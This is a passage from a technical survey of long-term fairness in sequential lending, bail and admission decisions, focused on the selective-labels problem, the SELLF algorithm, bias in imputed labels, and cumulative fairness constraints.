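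| Method | Lending: return | Group 1 | Group 2 | Admissions: return | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,869 | 95% | 42% | 194 | 100% | 22% |
| Altered advantage | 3,366 | 87% | 84% | 172 | 88% | 74% |
| ELBERT-PO | 3,636 | 100% | 98% | 202 | 100% | 92% |
| The paper's own method, with PPO | 3,583 | 100% | 100% | 192 | 100% | 100% |

ELBERT-PO nearly closed the gap in lending, with a return about 6 per cent lower. In a second lending task, where repayment also depended on a hidden trait, it closed the gap completely and had a slightly higher return than plain PPO.

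ELBERT-PO did much worse in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. Like the altered advantage and FOCOPS, it had repayment data only for accepted applicants, so it had no measured gap in equal opportunity to correct. Its true gap in lending was 0.30, compared with 0.38 for plain PPO. In the bail and school-admission tasks, which used other fairness criteria, its gaps were 0.12 and 0.18, larger than plain PPO's 0.09 and 0.15. These figures are averages of the gap at each step, so the study also judged ELBERT-PO by a different measure from the one it optimises.

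Equal benefit rates can leave people's finances very unequal. In the lending simulations of *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning ended up approving nearly every applicant under most of the fairness objectives tested, which would put both groups' benefit rates close to 1. Under the objectives based on equality of opportunity, a learner that took account of borrowers' outcomes and its own influence on applicants reduced the wealth gap by a factor of 3 to 15 and earned 6 to 7 times as much profit.

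### Raising the rate by shrinking demand

A bank can raise a group's benefit rate without making more loans. If it accepts 40 of 100 qualified people in group 2, the rate is 0.4. If its policy causes 50 of the other 60 to become unqualified, the rate rises to 40/50 = 0.8, even though the group is worse off.

The gradient can push a policy in this direction. In the numerical example above, a decision that removes one person from group 2's demand and leaves supply unchanged raises the group's rate by about 0.4/50 = 0.008, so the fairness term gives it half as much credit as the useful loan.

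Demand changed in the 2023 experiments. In lending, Xu and colleagues attribute the smaller gap mainly to higher supply and lower demand in the disadvantaged group, though elsewhere they describe the fall in demand as mild and the rise in supply as large. In the harder monitoring task, the gap closed largely because incidents became rarer at the worst-off site and, undesirably, more common at the best-off one.

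As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose adding ζN₂ to the objective when group 2 is the disadvantaged group, with a positive weight ζ if demand should stay high, as with qualified borrowers. If demand consists of infections or incidents, the weight would have to be negative. N₂ is an ordinary expected total, so the change only adds ζA_N2 to the advantage. They did not test this version because they saw no dramatic fall in demand in their tasks. A fixed weight does not guarantee a set level, so ζ would not guarantee a minimum number of qualified people.

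## Lending when repayment is seen only for accepted applicants

A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is called the problem of selective labels, because the bank's own decisions determine which labels it sees. Most of the methods described so far assume that the bank can calculate disparity in every round. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a May 2026 preprint by Giovani Valdrighi, Isabel Valera and Marcos Medeiros Raimundo, drops this assumption.

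The bank in the model doesn't know the transition model or many of the labels, but it knows its own profit. A loan earns 1 − k if the borrower repays and loses k otherwise, where k is the cost of lending. A refusal earns nothing, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The bank can therefore measure V_r but not V_g. It could not measure V_r either if the reward also counted correct refusals, as in one of the tests of R-TD3. Demographic parity avoids the problem with V_g because acceptance rates require no repayment data.

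### Why accepted applicants give the wrong gap

Equal-opportunity disparity calculated among accepted applicants only is always zero, because their acceptance rate is 100 per cent in both groups, however many good borrowers the bank turned away.

The shortcut also fails for other measures. In the first lending example, 600 of group 1's 1,000 applicants would repay, and the bank accepts 480 of them along with 20 applicants who would not. In group 2, 400 of 1,000 would repay, and the bank accepts 320 of them along with 40 who would not.

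| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification rate, all applicants | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Share of correct decisions, all applicants | 0.86 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Either measure, accepted applicants only | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The last row covers both measures because a decision to accept is correct exactly when the borrower repays. The shortcut understates the gap in qualification rates by about two thirds. For correct decisions, it makes the wrong group look worse off. The bank could also nearly close the gap among accepted applicants by refusing 27 of the 40 people in group 2 who would default, but the groups' qualification rates would still be 0.6 and 0.4.

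*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proved a similar result for a single round. If a prejudiced policy determined who entered the data, a new policy adjusted to be fair on those data shows the same prejudice in practice.

### Filling in the missing labels

Valdrighi and colleagues use a predictor trained on repayment records to estimate the probability that each refused applicant would have repaid. The bank uses that probability to randomly label each refused applicant as repaying or defaulting, then calculates an observed disparity from these predicted labels and the real labels of accepted applicants.

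Let m be the share of a group that the bank refuses, and e the average prediction error among those people (predicted label minus true label). For qualification-rate parity,

observed gap = true gap + (m₁e₁ − m₂e₂)

The labels of accepted applicants are correct, so any error in a group's observed rate comes from the refused applicants, who make up a share m of the group. Suppose the predictor slightly underestimates repayment in group 1 and greatly overestimates it in group 2.

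| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants | 500 | 640 |
| Of these, would repay | 120 | 80 |
| Of these, predicted to repay | 100 | 200 |
| Average error e | −0.04 | +0.1875 |
| Refusal rate m | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Bias m × e | −0.02 | +0.12 |
| True qualification rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Observed qualification rate | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The true gap is 0.20 and the bias is −0.02 − 0.12 = −0.14, so the bank observes a gap of 0.06. Equal errors would not cancel, because the refusal rates differ, and an error of +0.2 in both groups would give a bias of −0.028.

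A learning algorithm can exploit this bias. If the predictor overestimates how many refused applicants in group 2 are qualified, refusing more of the group's applicants raises its observed qualification rate and makes the bank look fairer.

For accuracy parity, which compares shares of correct decisions, the bias has the opposite sign, because predicting that a refused person would repay makes the refusal look like a mistake. For equal opportunity, the errors multiply each group's rate:

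observed rate = true rate × (1 − me/p)

where p is the group's observed qualification rate. The bank in the example accepts 80 per cent of would-be repayers in both groups, so equal opportunity holds. But the observed rates are 480/580 = 0.83 and 320/520 = 0.62. A bank that tried to correct this gap of 0.21 would create a real one.

### When a small observed gap is enough

Suppose the regulator tolerates a true disparity of at most ω in each round. For qualification-rate and accuracy parity, two conditions together are sufficient:

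- the observed disparity is at most ω/2
- the bias, m₁e₁ − m₂e₂, is at most ω/2 in absolute value

The true gap differs from the observed gap only by the bias, so it cannot exceed the sum of the two limits. With ω = 0.05, each limit is 0.025. The limits are equal for convenience, and any two that add up to ω would work.

For equal opportunity, both limits are multiplied by 1 − v, where v is the larger of the two groups' values of me/p. In the example, v is 0.12/0.52 ≈ 0.23, so the limits fall from 0.025 to about 0.019.

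### Estimating errors on people the bank refused

The bank cannot check the second condition directly, because e concerns people whose labels it never sees. It can estimate e from similar people whom it accepted in the past. The method, inverse propensity weighting, gives each accepted person a weight:

w = share of people like this among those refused now / their share among those accepted under any past policy

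Suppose 90 per cent of past borrowers had high scores and 10 per cent had low ones, while 20 per cent of the people the bank now refuses have high scores and 80 per cent have low ones. Dividing each group's share of the people refused by its share of past borrowers gives weights of about 0.22 for high scorers and 8 for low scorers. If the predictor overestimates repayment by 0.01 for high scorers and 0.10 for low scorers, its average error among past borrowers is 0.019. The weighted average is 0.082, which is the correct average error for the people refused.

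Large weights make the estimate unreliable because a few borrowers determine most of it. The margin of error grows with the square root of the average squared weight, which here is about 2.5. It would be 1.2 if half of past borrowers had low scores. A bank that sometimes lends to people it would normally refuse therefore gets a tighter bound on its unfairness. It can also reduce the bias by refusing fewer people in the group with the less reliable predictions.

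The method requires overlap, meaning that everyone the bank might refuse now must have had some chance of a loan under an earlier policy. Small chances add up across policies, so if ten past policies each accepted a certain type of applicant with probability 0.05, the chance of at least one acceptance is about 40 per cent.

The theorem that combines these steps has a gap. It bounds e only from above, but the proof needs a bound on its absolute value. If the estimated error is −0.30 and the margin is 0.32, the upper bound is only 0.02, even though the true error may well be −0.30. A matching lower bound would repair the proof. The margin also shrinks more slowly than the main text indicates, because the earlier theorem it rests on has an exponent of 3/8 instead of 1/2. Halving the margin therefore takes about six times as many borrowers, not four.

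The formula for the weights also assumes that the same mix of people applied under every past policy, although in the model, lending changes the applicants. It assumes, too, that the relation between features and repayment stays fixed. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, give a reason to doubt this second assumption. They find that one extra counted credit inquiry lowers a score by five points on average and, among people with earlier negative entries on their credit records, raises default by 3.2 percentage points over two years. If lenders' reactions to the lower score cause these defaults, a new lending policy could change how likely people with a given score are to repay.

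### The SELLF algorithm

Valdrighi and colleagues build these ideas into an algorithm called SELLF (selective labels in long-term fairness), which extends PPO. It repeats three steps:

1. The bank lends under its current policy, records who repays, and fills in labels for the people it refused.
2. It retrains the predictor on past borrowers, with more weight on those who resemble refused applicants.
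3. It updates the policy, with one penalty for observed disparity above ω/2 and another for large squared weights, multiplied by each group's refusal rate.

The second penalty encourages the bank to explore. In tests with accuracy parity, the difference between true and observed disparity grew early in training when this penalty was weak and approached zero when it was stronger. Without the penalty, the largest weight in the disadvantaged group exceeded 150, compared with about 10 in the other group. The strongest setting made the bank accept too many people and produced the highest true disparity.

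Both penalties have fixed strengths, so SELLF encourages the sufficient conditions but does not enforce them. The researchers chose the strengths by trying 12 combinations.

### Comparison with an agent that sees every label

The experiments are semi-synthetic. The starting population and the relation between features and labels come from real records, but the researchers chose how people respond to decisions. In lending, scores run from 1 to 10, and a borrower's score rises by one after repayment and falls by one after default. In bail decisions, reoffending after release adds to a person's record. In school admissions, based on a Brazilian national exam, a place on a preparatory course makes a student more likely to pass later. The fairness criterion is equal opportunity for lending, accuracy parity for bail and qualification-rate parity for admissions, each with ω = 0.05.

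The main comparison is with Yu and colleagues' altered advantage method, which is given the true disparity. In the table, "gain" is the change from a starting balance of 1,000.

| Agent | Lending: disparity | Gain | Bail: disparity | Gain | School: disparity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness term | 0.38 | 625 | 0.09 | −1 | 0.15 | 220 |
| Altered advantage, all labels | 0.05 | 157 | 0.08 | −80 | 0.12 | 69 |
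| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 | 0.05 | −9 | 0.12 | 132 |
| SELLF with automatic refusals | 0.05 | 326 | 0.02 | −44 | 0.14 | 158 |

The fairness methods that used only accepted applicants' labels had lending disparities of at least 0.30, compared with 0.03 for SELLF in the paper's results table (0.05 in its text), so filling in the missing labels clearly helped. Fairness still cost SELLF about 60 per cent of the profit that plain PPO made.

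In all three tasks, SELLF earned more than the agent that saw every label. Extra information cannot lower the best achievable result, so that agent had not found the best fair policy, and beating it does not prove that hidden labels are harmless. The researchers trained each algorithm only once and tested it ten times, so the results do not show how much they would vary between training runs.

The last row shows a version of SELLF that always refuses people whose acceptance probability is below 0.25. This version violates the overlap assumption but did about as well as the standard one, so the guarantee does not fully explain the results.

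Further tests used other fairness criteria. For accuracy parity in lending, SELLF's disparity averaged 0.07, worse than plain PPO's 0.04, and it rose during the run, possibly because exploration led the bank to accept people who then defaulted. For qualification-rate parity in lending, the disparity started at 0.43 and stayed at 0.42 for every agent, including the one with all the labels. Loans to people with low scores tended to lower their scores further. For equal opportunity in bail decisions, two agents reached zero disparity by refusing bail to everyone.

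### Whom to explore

Exploration has been studied for longer in the simpler case where decisions do not change the population. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) argued for random policies when labels exist only for positive decisions, and found that learning a decision rule directly worked better than learning to predict first. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (2019) requires false positive rates on the true population to be approximately equal across groups in every round, with only a tiny probability of any violation.

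If a bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay and never explores, it can keep making the same mistake because it refuses the people whose repayment would have corrected it. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) finds that cut-offs can then be too high and exclude too many minority applicants.

The harm from exploration depends on which applicants the bank chooses. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) describes three options for applicants between clear acceptance and clear refusal: pick them at random, favour those more likely to repay, or consider only those whose confidence interval includes the cut-off. SELLF's penalty encourages exploration most in the group with more refusals and larger weights. This is often the disadvantaged group, so its members also suffer more of the harm from loans they cannot repay.

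### From a limit on each round to a limit on the total

SELLF aims to maximise total reward while keeping disparity below ω in every round. The split into a true gap and a bias carries over to a cumulative constraint because it holds in each round and can be added up. If B_t is an upper limit on the size of the bias in round t, then for qualification-rate and accuracy parity

total true disparity ≤ total observed disparity + B₁ + B₂ + … + B_H

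The bank meets V_g ≥ c if the expected value of the right-hand side is at most H − c. It no longer has to keep each part below ω/2 in every round, which suits a bank whose predictor improves over time. Suppose H = 10 and c = 9, so H − c = 1, and the limit on the bias is 0.08 in each of the first five rounds and 0.02 in each of the last five. These limits add up to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for observed gaps. Under a stepwise limit of ω = 0.1, the early rounds would fail, because the bias may exceed ω/2 = 0.05.

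The reweighting also carries over, but the bank needs a higher confidence level for each round's bound. If each bound fails with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one of ten fails could be as high as 0.5. A Lagrange multiplier would have to replace SELLF's penalty for observed disparity, because the penalty does not track the total.

Errors in the fairness score can add up quickly. If the bank underestimates disparity by 0.05 in each of ten rounds and measures a total of 1, the true total is 1.5 and V_g is 8.5 instead of 9. The errors are likely to have the same sign each round, because the same predictor always fills in the labels and refused applicants provide no data to correct it. Independent random errors of the same typical size would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.16 in the total.

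Random errors can also make the bank look less fair than it is. Disparity is an absolute value, so errors in either direction count as a gap. If the true gap is zero and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the bank measures an average disparity of 0.04 per round, which adds up to about 0.4 over ten rounds.

L-UCBFair's guarantee assumes a fully observed state, so it fails when the measured score has a steady bias. Distortion calculated from the biased score could still grow only as √K over K episodes, while true distortion grew by up to 0.5 per episode, or 5,000 over 10,000 episodes. The multiplier would not correct this, because it responds to the measured score. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* describes the same danger for single decisions, where biased reward estimates skew the disparity used to set the multipliers.

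The bank can protect itself by raising the threshold by the largest bias it thinks possible, from 9 to 9.5 in the example. This reduces profit, and if the bias could be 0.1 per round, the threshold would rise to 10 and permit no observed gap.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) illustrates how much hidden information can reduce reward under a cumulative constraint. An agent moved around a grid with a cumulative cost limit of about 0.692. With full information, the best policy earned a reward of 4.16. When the agent received only noisy and ambiguous signals about its position, the best policy found earned 3.43, about 18 per cent less, and kept further away from risky areas. The example does not involve fairness, and nobody appears to have measured the corresponding loss for a cumulative fairness constraint with selective labels.

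Repayment labels arrive late even for accepted borrowers. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) proves a regret bound for delayed labels, but its learner updates its fairness estimates immediately. Immediate updates would suit demographic parity better than equal opportunity, which depends on repayment.

### Lenders with a fixed cut-off

Many banks refuse everyone below a certain score, so they have no past borrowers who resemble the people they refuse. SELLF cannot handle such cut-offs, as its developers acknowledged in October 2026. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) instead assumes that the repayment probability changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of score. If this limit is 0.15 and people with a score of 5 repay with probability 0.6, the probability is between 0.45 and 0.75 for a score of 4 and between 0.3 and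 0.9 for a score of 3. The bank then retrains its model against the worst case within these ranges.

In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came close to one trained with every label, whereas training only on accepted applicants produced a noticeably different model. But a bank with a strict cut-off cannot learn the fixed amount from accepted applicants alone, and the main experiments assumed it was known. The fairness penalty compared only the groups' average scores, which require no labels. The experiment therefore tested whether the bank could predict well with selective labels, but did not test whether it could measure a fairness score that depends on them.

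Without any assumption about refused applicants, the bank can only place each group's qualification rate within a wide range. In the example with 1,000 applicants per group, group 1's rate could be anything from 0.48 (if no refused applicant would repay) to 0.98 (if all would), and group 2's anything from 0.32 to 0.96. The true gap could be as large as 0.66 in group 1's favour or 0.48 in group 2's.

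*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies which combinations of accuracy and fairness are achievable for an unchanging population. These combinations can be determined exactly under two conditions. Applicants with any given recorded features must have some chance of being accepted (overlap), and among people with the same recorded features, those accepted and those refused must be equally likely to repay. The second condition holds automatically when an algorithm decides only on recorded features, but it may fail for old decisions by loan officers who met the applicants. Without these conditions, one can sometimes still find a policy that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, regardless of whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Fairness in this last result is measured by acceptance rates.

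*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that even unlimited records from the same selection process can leave a predictor's largest errors unknown. Recovering a few well-chosen missing outcomes helps much more than adding such records. In tests on loans with known outcomes, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then revealed about 16 per cent of the hidden ones. Choosing the most informative ones removed a median of 61 per cent of the estimated uncertainty, compared with 16 per cent for a random choice. A bank might get missing outcomes by checking whether people it refused repaid loans from other lenders, as long as those loans had similar terms.
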